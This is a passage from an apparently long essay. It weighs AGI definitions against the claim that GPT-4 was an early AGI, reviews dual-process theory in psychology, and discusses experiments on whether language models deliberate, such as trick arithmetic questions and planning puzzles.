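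Chollet's definition gives degrees of intelligence but no threshold at which a model becomes an AGI. Models have moved up the scale. GPT-5.6 scored above 90 per cent on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the puzzle test that grew out of his paper, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

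### Levels of breadth and performance

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier accounts of AGI and related ideas, including the Turing test and the 1997 article on military technology in which the term first appeared. It concludes that a definition should cover what a system can do, not how it does it, and should require both breadth and quality but not a body. It then defines six levels of performance and distinguishes narrow systems from general ones at each level.

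| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
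| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023 |

To qualify for a performance level, a general system has to reach that level's minimum on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models of September 2023 were "Competent" at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs. They classed the models as "Emerging AGI" because they were no better than "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

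This definition is the most favourable to Bubeck, because an "emerging AGI" sounds much like an early and incomplete one. But the bar is low, since Llama 2 also met it. Morris and colleagues also say that many earlier ideas of AGI correspond best to Level 2, which no public system had reached. And they say a system must be able to learn new tasks to count as general, so GPT-4 qualifies only if learning that lasts for one conversation is enough.

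It is harder to tell when a model reaches Level 2 than the table suggests. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), still counted GPT-4.5 as emerging. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also objected that Morris and colleagues treat breadth as all or nothing, and proposed five grades of it. A model's level depends on how it does at most tasks, so strong results in one subject aren't enough to establish it. The model has to be tested across many subjects and compared with people. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), concedes that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

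### A scored list of abilities

The most exact rival definition also draws on psychology, but from a better source. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of results on human tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The paper scores an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, so an AGI would score 100.

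| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, GPT-4 is not an AGI, and many of the abilities it lacks are ones that "Sparks of AGI" said it had. They gave it zero for every part of on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems without relying on familiar routines and includes deduction, induction, planning and theory of mind. The zero for theory of mind may partly reflect the choice of test. GPT-4 matched or beat nearly two thousand people on false-belief stories but did badly on altered versions, and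 Hendrycks and colleagues' sample question is an altered story, about a shopper who picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside. Whether a model counts as an AGI therefore depends as much on how each ability is tested as on which abilities are listed.

The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Sight and hearing account for 20 of the 100 points, which puts a model that worked with text at a disadvantage. Leaving both out changes little, raising GPT-4 to 34 per cent of the remaining points and GPT-5 to 59. Counting only knowledge, literacy and mathematics, roughly what schools test, gives GPT-4 60 per cent and GPT-5 97. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 points and still have a kind of amnesia because it cannot store memories. They recommend publishing the score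 for each ability.

GPT-5 gained 7 points for reasoning and none for storing memories, so by this definition it was closer to AGI but had not reached it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, reaches the same conclusion about the systems of 2025, because the standard is parity with an educated adult across the whole profile of abilities. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't list scores for any model after GPT-5.

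One of the 33 authors of this definition is Gary Marcus.

### Would a calculator count?

Any definition that requires breadth is enough to answer Marcus's question about the calculator, Siri and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Morris and colleagues place the calculator at Level 0 and Siri among the narrow systems. A calculator acquires no skills, so it has no intelligence by Chollet's measure. On the list that Marcus later helped to write, the calculator might get one point for fast arithmetic, and perhaps two more if the examiner ignored the word problems.

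His question still exposes a fault in the wording of the claim. A calculator has a small part of one of the seven abilities in the 1994 definition, and GPT-4 had four or five, so both are incomplete. Unless "Sparks of AGI" specifies how much may be missing, they differ only in degree, and anyone can set the threshold low enough to include the system they favour. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common failing in the field. Researchers leave the goal underspecified, which makes their claims irrefutable.

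"Early" has a more definite meaning, because it implies something about what comes later. The gliders of the 1890s count as early aeroplanes because engineers later turned gliders into aeroplanes by adding engines and controls. Airships of the same decade also flew, but aeroplanes did not develop from them. People could be sure of this difference only afterwards. Similarly, GPT-4 was an early AGI if its successors acquire the missing abilities through additions to the same basic design, but not if AGI turns out to need a quite different design. Bubeck's team left that second possibility open when they suggested that progress might require something beyond next-word prediction.

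Some simple additions would have made the claim refutable in 2023. "Sparks of AGI" could have set a minimum score for each ability, on new questions written by someone else, and reported every attempt. It could also have named the abilities whose absence would disqualify a system, and predicted which gaps later models of the same kind would close, and by when. Marcus had published something similar a year earlier, as Morris and colleagues note. He defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence with human-like resourcefulness and reliability, and attached five tasks that a machine could clearly fail: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues doubt that passing all five would be enough to qualify as AGI.

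Evidence since then supports calling GPT-4 an "early" AGI more strongly for reasoning than for learning. GPT-5, which descended from GPT-4, got most of the points for on-the-spot reasoning but still got none for storing what it had learned. That was one of the two additions Bubeck thought would justify calling GPT-4's successors AGI.

### Three announcements that AGI has arrived

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued that GPT-4 and its competitors already were AGIs, without the qualifiers "early" or "incomplete". They held that the important property is generality. These models could discuss almost any topic, perform a wide range of tasks, work in many languages, handle more than text, and pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but replied that it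 has to come with performance, so a model that can attempt mathematics and programming but is not reliably correct is not yet good enough.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both accept that GPT-4 did many things, a lot of them badly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call such a system an AGI with faults, while Morris and colleagues would call it an emerging AGI.

In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, made a more careful case in Nature about the newer models. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They granted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but said we can reason from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Their main argument about method,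 quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that people judge each other to be intelligent from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that, in fairness, machines should be judged the same way. They concluded that current models have general intelligence by that standard.

They answered a long list of objections, several of which would also count against GPT-4. Models don't form their own goals, but neither would an oracle that answered every question correctly when asked. Models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. This last reply is true of chess, but it doesn't address Chollet's point, which is about how the two masters would do at the next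 unfamiliar game.

Philosophers who commented on the essay at Daily Nous raised other objections. Daniel Story pointed out that the essay uses human abilities as its standard, yet accuses critics who bring up bodies of an "anthropocentric bias". Tim Maudlin objected to the argument from fairness. He argued that a gigantic table storing a good reply to every possible question would pass any test of conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't consist only of giving good answers. He added that how a thing was made matters. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a shop known to stock convincing imitations. That is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person. Maudlin goes further and says that no performance could be enough by itself, which puts him at odds with every definition based only on what a system can do.

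Marcus and two colleagues replied in Nature as well. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and his co-authors confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility.

The announcement that got the most attention contained almost no argument. At a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler, a technology writer, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman also guessed that people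 would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Outside researchers told Live Science that Astra's record scores depended on heavy optimisation of the prompts.

"Not unreasonable to feel" is even weaker than "could reasonably be viewed", and just as hard to refute. By the definition in OpenAI's charter, an AGI must be highly autonomous and do better than people at most work that has economic value, but Brockman did not say that Astra met this standard. Morris and colleagues match the charter's definition to Level 4, two levels above the one they think fits many existing definitions.

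Brockman's date also conflicts with the others, so the people who say that AGI is here disagree about which model was the first to achieve it. If AGI arrived in the autumn of 2026, GPT-4 was not AGI in 2023, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed it three years too early.

### Whether the term is any use

For some critics, this confusion over the term is the main finding. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, published in Science, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) pointed out that companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would bring, even though people in the field hotly dispute what the term means, "or whether it means anything coherent at all". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also stopped expecting a clear answer. He said in a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial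 General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop using AGI as their guiding goal and pursue several specific goals instead. They argue that the familiar word creates an illusion of consensus and hides disagreements about values. Calling a mind intelligent, like calling a body healthy, involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having, so testing can't produce a neutral definition. One could reply that a vague goal can still be useful, and that Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues have made this one much more precise. But their definitions differ, and GPT-4 is an emerging AGI under the first and about a quarter of an AGI under the second.

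In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. They think that for every way of scoring this ability, another about equally plausible one will give a very different result, because there are very many possible goals and environments and no natural way to weight them. "Human-level" is no better as a standard, in their view, because people keep revising it when machines reach it and it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. Humans learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, and tests based on what dolphins do well would be different.

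They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than a child at others, and liable to odd mistakes even in its best subjects. GPT-4 answered that someone looking at a clear bag of popcorn would expect chocolate. If AI is strange in this way, that mistake does not show that GPT-4 lacked general intelligence. Its high mark in the bar exam was also no evidence that it could do the rest of a lawyer's job. The exam is useful for people because those who can pass it tend to be able to do the job too, but nobody had shown that the same was true of a language model.

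Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that some systems are broader than others. Chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, they write, and GPT-4 was broader than earlier language models by similar measures. The modest claim in the "Sparks" abstract, that GPT-4 showed more general intelligence than previous AI models, therefore needs no exact definition. The claim that it was an early AGI does, and "Sparks" had withdrawn its definition. The paper's statement that GPT-4 could not plan ahead is easier to test than either claim because it names a single ability.

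## What counts as slow, deliberate thinking

System 2 is the name for slow, effortful thinking in dual-process theory, the view in psychology that people think in two different ways. People use it to check a sum or an alibi as well as to plan, so critics who said that language models lack System 2 were not just saying that GPT-4 could not plan ahead. Psychologists have argued for decades about what separates the two ways of thinking, and their answers determine what would count as evidence that a machine can deliberate.

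### From four cards to two systems

The theory grew out of a card puzzle. In the 1960s the English psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides were A, D, 3 and 7. He asked which cards they had to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the A and the 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 3 could. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich report in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) that only about 10 per cent of people get this right. Most choose the A alone or the A and the 3, the cards the rule mentions.

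Wason and Evans, his former student, noticed that people who made the usual mistake defended it with logical-sounding reasons. In 1975 they proposed that one process had made the choice and another had supplied the reasons afterwards. To test this, they told different groups that different solutions were correct and asked each group to explain why. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and were generally confident in those reasons. In *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016), Evans credits Wason's work with starting the dual-process theory of reasoning.

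Later theorists disagreed about how the two processes interact. Steven Sloman argued in 1996 that an associative process and a rule-based one run side by side, so that a person can be drawn to two contradictory answers at once. Daniel Kahneman, whose 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the theory famous, thought that the fast process first produces an answer, which the slow process may then correct or leave unchanged. Evans and Stanovich agree with Kahneman about this.

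Stanovich introduced the names System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral labels for about a dozen similar theories. By 2004 he had counted 23 such theories. He and Evans now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing instead, because the old names suggest two separate systems in the brain, when "System 1" covers many different things, such as emotional reactions, habits and well-practised skills. They also separate the few features that define each type from the many that usually go with it.

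| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (deliberate) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself once something triggers it; needs no working memory | Needs working memory; keeps what is merely supposed apart from what is believed |
| Typical features | Fast, parallel, unconscious, associative, often biased | Slow, one step at a time, conscious, rule-based, more often correct |

Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. The other defining feature of Type 2 thinking, which Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, makes hypothetical thinking possible. In an example from the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, someone who wants an apple from a tree imagines knocking it down with a stone, without coming to believe that the real apple has fallen.

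The same essay argues that deliberate thinking consists largely of automatic steps. Kahneman's example of a System 2 task was 17 × 24. A person might recall that 10 × 24 is 240, keep that in mind, work out in a similar way that 7 × 24 is 168, and add the two to get 408. Each step is quick and needs little thought, and working memory carries the results from one to the next. Evans and Stanovich don't draw this conclusion, but it fits their definition. If the argument is right, a system may be able to deliberate even if every one of its steps is automatic.

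The best evidence for two processes comes from experiments that disturb one of them. In 1983 Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from premises, and 71 per cent wrongly accepted this argument: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive. Only 10 per cent accepted an argument of the same form with the unbelievable conclusion that some millionaires are not rich, so people were judging partly by whether they believed the conclusion. When later researchers made people hurry, or gave them something to remember at the same time, belief influenced the answers more and logic less. The answers moved towards the intuitive response, whereas they should have become more random if the task had simply become harder.

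### The bat and the ball

In the best-known example in this literature, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball.

Nearly everyone who hasn't seen the problem before first thinks of 10 cents. The total splits easily into $1 and 10 cents, and the phrase "$1 more" prompts people to subtract $1 from $1.10. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

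The slow way is to call the price of the ball *b*. The bat then costs *b* + 1.00, so

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, which gives the correct total of $1.10. Someone who starts from the wrong answer can also reach the right one by supposing the ball costs 10 cents, working out the total, noticing that it isn't $1.10 and trying again. This takes working memory and hypothetical thinking, the two defining features of Type 2 thinking.

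People can also reach the right answer quickly. In every problem of this kind, the cheaper item costs half of the total minus the price difference. Anyone who has solved a few of them can halve the leftover 10 cents without thinking about the bat at all, so we can't tell from the answer "5 cents" how a person reached it.

### Do the features belong together?

Critics of two-system theories focused on the long lists of features attributed to each system. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul questioned in 2009 whether these features occur together, and complained that the theories lacked conceptual clarity. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer quantified the objection in 2011. Six pairs of opposite features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but if there were exactly two systems, each with its full set of features, only 2 of those combinations should occur.

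In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh of Yale collected examples of combinations of features that the lists rule out. A skilled typist hits the keys without consciously choosing them but starts typing only when they intend to. The first feature is supposed to be typical of System 1 and the second of System 2. In the bat-and-ball problem, the answer of 10 cents is uncontrollable, since no experiment has made people think first of 8 or 13 cents instead. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem. Melnikoff and Bargh concluded that psychologists should abandon the division into two types.

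Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues replied that their theory needs only one feature to separate the two types of thinking, and that the other features are correlates. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a defining feature can't predict anything unless it correlates with other features. They also quoted recent papers in which their opponents still listed "slow" and "conscious" together.

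The rejoinder exposes an inconsistency, but it works less well against what Evans and Stanovich had written in 2013. They predicted that filling up a person's working memory would disrupt deliberate answers but not intuitive ones, and the experiments on belief show that pattern. Another commentary, *Only One?* (2013), objected that their model ends up much like the single-process theories they oppose. The dispute is still open, but both sides could accept the practical advice in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior*. It says researchers should test which features a process has rather than infer some from others, which means they can't conclude that an answer is deliberate just because it took a long time.

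### How the terms entered AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, brought the distinction to a large AI audience in a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. He said that deep learning had so far succeeded mostly at System 1 tasks, such as perception, which people do intuitively and unconsciously. System 2 covered reasoning, planning, understanding causes and combining familiar parts in new ways. Bengio expected new designs and training methods to extend deep learning to these tasks. He thought a key ingredient would be attention, already the central operation in transformers, because it could focus a network on a few concepts at a time.

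Bengio divided tasks into two lists, whereas the psychologists were distinguishing between processes. A person who has memorised that 17 × 24 is 408 does a System 2 task in a System 1 way. Similarly, a machine's success at a task on Bengio's second list does not show whether it deliberated.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) made a claim about the process in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describing language models as "giant non-veridical memories akin to an external System 1 for us all". Non-veridical means that they do not reproduce exactly what went into them. In his account, a model rebuilds a likely text word by word, which he calls approximate retrieval, and this explains both its apparent creativity and its invented facts. Principled reasoning often requires a difficult search for a solution, and he saw nothing in how the models are trained or used to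 suggest that they carry one out. His argument relies on how the models are designed, and it could be wrong if training on text produces abilities that nobody would predict from the training method.

Researchers still apply the labels "System 1" and "System 2" to language models in opposite ways. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, call the models "System 1 machines by design", because they work with learned statistical associations and have no separate part for manipulating symbols. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines", because they write one token after another and can reason in steps, which makes them slow compared with programs that return a decision in a single pass. The two works hardly disagree about how the models operate, but Abramski, Rossetti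 and Stella classify them by the lack of a symbolic part, while Roitman relies mainly on their slow, serial output. Evans and Stanovich treat neither as a defining feature.

### What deliberation is not

Long output is easy to mistake for deliberation, since a model can fill a page with remarks that don't affect its answer. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to separate style from length. They took 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and a step-by-step one, and rewrote the answers until both kinds averaged 82 to 84 tokens. They then trained copies of two small open models to prefer one kind or the other. On one set of arithmetic problems, a Llama model trained on step-by-step answers got 90 per cent right, and one trained on intuitive answers got 81 per cent. On a test of common sense, the intuitive model did better, scoring 68 per cent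 against 61 for the step-by-step model. The length of the training examples can't explain these differences. But the step-by-step models also wrote longer answers in the tests, so the extra tokens may still have contributed.

Planning, or working out a series of actions before taking the first, is one use of deliberation. People can also plan without deliberating, as when they pack for a trip they take every month, and deliberate without planning, as when they check a proof. Search, or going systematically through possibilities, is closer to deliberation because it involves comparing them. But Deep Blue searched huge numbers of chess positions and could not have applied the method to anything except chess.

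Handling symbols by explicit rules isn't enough either, since a pocket calculator does that. Sloman defined the slow process by its use of rules, but Evans has pointed out that any automatic process a computer can model follows rules in some sense. Abramski and colleagues built some networks that linked words by free association and others that linked them by definitions and categories, as a stand-in for System 2 knowledge. In the human data, gender stereotypes were weaker in the second kind, while two small language models showed no consistent pattern. These results are evidence about how the models' knowledge is organised, but provide little evidence about whether the models can work through a problem.

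Bengio tied System 2 to consciousness, as many psychologists have. Evans and Stanovich don't, partly because researchers dispute what consciousness is and partly because both types of processing have conscious and unconscious aspects. For example, a speaker knows what she means to say but is mostly unaware of the grammar she uses to say it. A machine might therefore deliberate without being conscious, so evidence that it deliberates would not show that it is conscious.

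### Four observable marks

Nobody can measure a language model's working memory the way psychologists measure a person's. But the theory implies that deliberation should affect behaviour, and four of these effects can be observed in both machines and people.

| Mark | Why deliberation should produce it | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort rises with difficulty | Working memory is small, so a harder problem takes more steps | Padding, or a habit of writing more when the question is long |
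| Comparison of alternatives | Hypothetical thinking allows someone to try out an answer before believing it | A list of options written after the choice |
| Detection and repair of errors | The slow process can overrule the first answer | Changing an answer because the user objected |
| Success on unfamiliar problems | No practised response is available | Earlier training on very similar problems |

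None of these marks is enough on its own to show deliberate thinking. A heating system works harder on a colder day, and a chess computer compares moves. Each mark also needs its own test. To see whether a model repairs errors, for example, a researcher has to compare how often it changes right answers and wrong ones, because a model that changes both equally often has not detected its errors.

The marks are more useful for showing that a system can deliberate than for showing that it can't. Evans and Stanovich stress that people who can reason carefully often don't, depending on their motives, habits and confidence in their first answer. About 90 per cent of people fail Wason's card puzzle, but nobody concludes that they lack System 2. Repeated failure would be stronger evidence that a system can't deliberate if it continued when the system had time, instructions to check its work and all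 the necessary knowledge.

### Trick questions for successive models

The most direct attempt to find System 1 and System 2 in language models used questions like the bat-and-ball problem. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 onwards. They added GPT-4 before the work appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in 2023. They wrote new questions because the famous ones were probably in the training data, along with their answers.

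Their 150 trick sums came in three kinds, with 50 of each. The first was the bat-and-ball problem with different goods, such as a potato and a camera, and different prices. The second asked how long 4 people need to make 4 jackets if 7 people make 7 jackets in 7 hours. The answer is 7 hours, since each person makes one jacket in that time, but "4 hours" continues the pattern of the numbers. The third asked when a cave was half full if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills it in 60 days. The answer is day 59, though day 30 is tempting. Another 50 questions tested general knowledge by hiding a false assumption, for example by asking where on their bodies whales have their gills.

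The researchers also gave each of 500 people four randomly chosen questions, and excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model or other help. They marked answers as correct, intuitive (the mistake the question invites) or neither.

| Who answered | Trick sums: correct | Trick sums: intuitive | False assumptions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
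| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 95% | 0% | 88% |

The earliest models mostly produced nonsense or evasions, such as "a lot". As the models got better at understanding the questions, they began to make the human mistake, and the largest GPT-3 models made it more often than people did. The mistake suddenly became much rarer with ChatGPT. GPT-3 had answered the sums with a phrase such as "30 days", but ChatGPT nearly always wrote out its working, sometimes with equations and logarithms.

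Hagendorff and colleagues then tested whether writing out the steps made the difference. When they added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the questions, GPT-3 wrote out steps every time. It then gave the tempting wrong answer in 29 per cent of cases, down from 80, but its correct answers rose only to 28 per cent because it made many other mistakes in those steps. On the questions with false assumptions, asking it to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions tripled its score to 54 per cent.

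The opposite instruction had surprisingly little effect on the newer models. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, both versions of ChatGPT stopped writing steps. GPT-3.5 did about as well as before. GPT-4 fell from 95 to 88 per cent correct and gave the tempting answer 10 per cent of the time, up from zero. Writing out steps had therefore helped GPT-4 on some problems, but it could solve most problems without doing so.

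Hagendorff and colleagues describe this as well-developed intuition. They didn't think it could be hidden deliberation, and Kosinski said in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) that the models have no "internal reasoning loops". To see whether practice could produce such intuition, the researchers showed GPT-3 solved examples before each problem. Two examples raised its score on the jacket problems from 2 to 92 per cent, and seven raised it on the doubling problems from 12 to 92 per cent. On the bat-and-ball problems, it took about thirty examples to raise the score from 0 to 78 per cent. This order makes sense because the jacket problems require only repeating a number in the question, the doubling problems require only subtracting 1, and the bat-and-ball problems require a subtraction and a division.

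A model that has learned these shortcuts doesn't need to deliberate, and ChatGPT's training data may have included enough similar puzzles for it to learn them. The questions had new wording but followed three templates, so success on them is weak evidence for the fourth mark, solving unfamiliar problems. Practice explains less of the result on the questions with false assumptions, which had no common template, but GPT-4 handled most of those without written steps too. Noticing that whales don't have gills may depend more on recalling a fact than on reasoning step by step.

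GPT-4's correct answers don't show that it had acquired System 2, because a good System 1 can produce the same answers. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys have reported evidence that people, too, can solve the bat-and-ball problem correctly by intuition. GPT-3's wrong answers don't show that it was incapable of anything better, since adding a single sentence or a few examples changed them. The experiment measured whether models fell into a trap and how often they wrote out steps, but not whether models wrote more steps for harder problems or how often they noticed and corrected their own mistakes.

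### Bias when models reason more

Many newer models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, so researchers can vary the amount directly. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, 2026) used this setting to test shopping agents, which are programs that operate a web page for a user. They ran 3,600 agents on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning either off or high. Each agent chose one product from each of six categories in a simulated grocery shop. Some saw an ordinary page, some saw a page with a product already selected, and some saw a cue that appealed to social influence.

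Both kinds of nudge worked. With high reasoning, preselecting a product had less effect on average, as one might expect if reasoning overrules an automatic response, but the social cue had more. Halimeh and colleagues had predicted something like this from dual-process theory, in which defaults work automatically and social influence works through reflection. Their result also agrees with Evans and Stanovich, who call it a fallacy that deliberate thinking always corrects bias. Following the social cue may not have been a mistake, though, because other people's preferences can be a sensible reason for choosing a product.

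The experiment can't show that the agents deliberated in the psychologists' sense, so Halimeh and colleagues compare only observable behaviour. They also note that people shift between fast and slow thinking as the situation requires, whereas training and settings largely fix how much these models reason. The high reasoning setting also affected models differently, weakening the influence of the default mainly in each company's larger model and strengthening the influence of the social cue mainly in the smaller ones.

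## The argument that next-word prediction leaves no room for deliberation

Some critics argued from the way GPT-4 produced text, without testing it, that it did not deliberate. The "Sparks" paper made a cautious version of this argument, calling the model's lack of planning a likely consequence of autoregressive generation, or writing one token at a time. Newport went much further in an essay on Bubeck's results. He called language models "incapable of recurrence or iteration" and concluded that they could never truly plan, no matter how large they became or how intensely companies trained them.

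Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The model does a fixed number of computing steps, one after another, for each token.
2. Some problems need more steps in sequence than that.
3. The model can't take back a token once it has written it.
4. Therefore the model can't deliberate.

A language model computes each token in a fixed number of steps, and some problems very probably need more. The simplest way of generating text also never changes a token once it is written. But it doesn't follow that next-word prediction leaves no room for deliberation, because the limit on steps applies to a single token and an answer may contain thousands.

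### A sum, a puzzle and a poem

The authors of "Sparks" gave GPT-4 sums such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157. On paper, someone might work it out as follows:

116 × 114 = 11,600 + 1,624 = 13,224

178 × 157 = 17,800 + 10,146 = 27,946

13,224 + 27,946 = 41,170

A model that answers straight away writes the result from left to right, so it needs the leading digits first, but these depend on what carries over from the columns to their right. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" reports that when GPT-4 was told to write down all the intermediate steps before giving the solution, its accuracy rose to 100 per cent for numbers between 1 and 40, and to 90 per cent for numbers between 1 and 200.

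GPT-4 could do the steps of a problem when it wrote them out, but often failed when it had to do them all within the few passes that produced a direct answer. This narrower description fits the result better than the one in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which took the errors in direct answers as a sign that GPT-4 could not plan ahead. Writing out the steps did not remove every error. In the Microsoft Research interview, Bubeck said that GPT-4 very often skipped a step, as if it had decided that the step was unnecessary, and he thought of this as a kind of hallucination by omission.

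Bubeck's favourite demonstration was a puzzle in which he gave the model an equation such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asked it to change one digit so that the total became, say, 615, which is 27 more.

| Digit | Effect of raising it by 1 | Can changing it add exactly 27? |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 | Adds 7 | No, 27 is not a multiple of 7 |
| The 7 next to it | Adds 3 | No, it would have to become 16 |
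| The 2 in 21 | Adds 270 | No |
| The 1 in 21 | Adds 27 | Yes, 21 becomes 22 |
| The 2 in 27 | Adds 210 | No |
| The 7 in 27 | Adds 21 | No |

The new sum is 21 + 594 = 615. The 1 doesn't stand out in the equation, so most people would find it by trying a change, calculating the new total and rejecting the change if the total is wrong. They would do this before naming a digit. According to Bubeck, GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random and failed.

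Newport reports that GPT-4 also failed on an easier version that Bubeck showed in his talk at MIT. The task was to make 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 equal 106 instead of 92, which only requires changing the 4 to a 6. Bubeck said then that the arithmetic was shaky. Weak arithmetic is a different problem from poor planning, since a model that considered all the right changes would still fail if it miscalculated the totals.

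The poem had to make sense and end with its first line in reverse. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so it had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I", which is not a sentence. "Winter follows autumn" would have worked as a first line, because "Autumn follows winter" is also a sentence. GPT-4 reversed the word order correctly, so its mistake was choosing an unsuitable first line. One reader of the paper had suspected instead that GPT-4 didn't understand what "reverse" meant.

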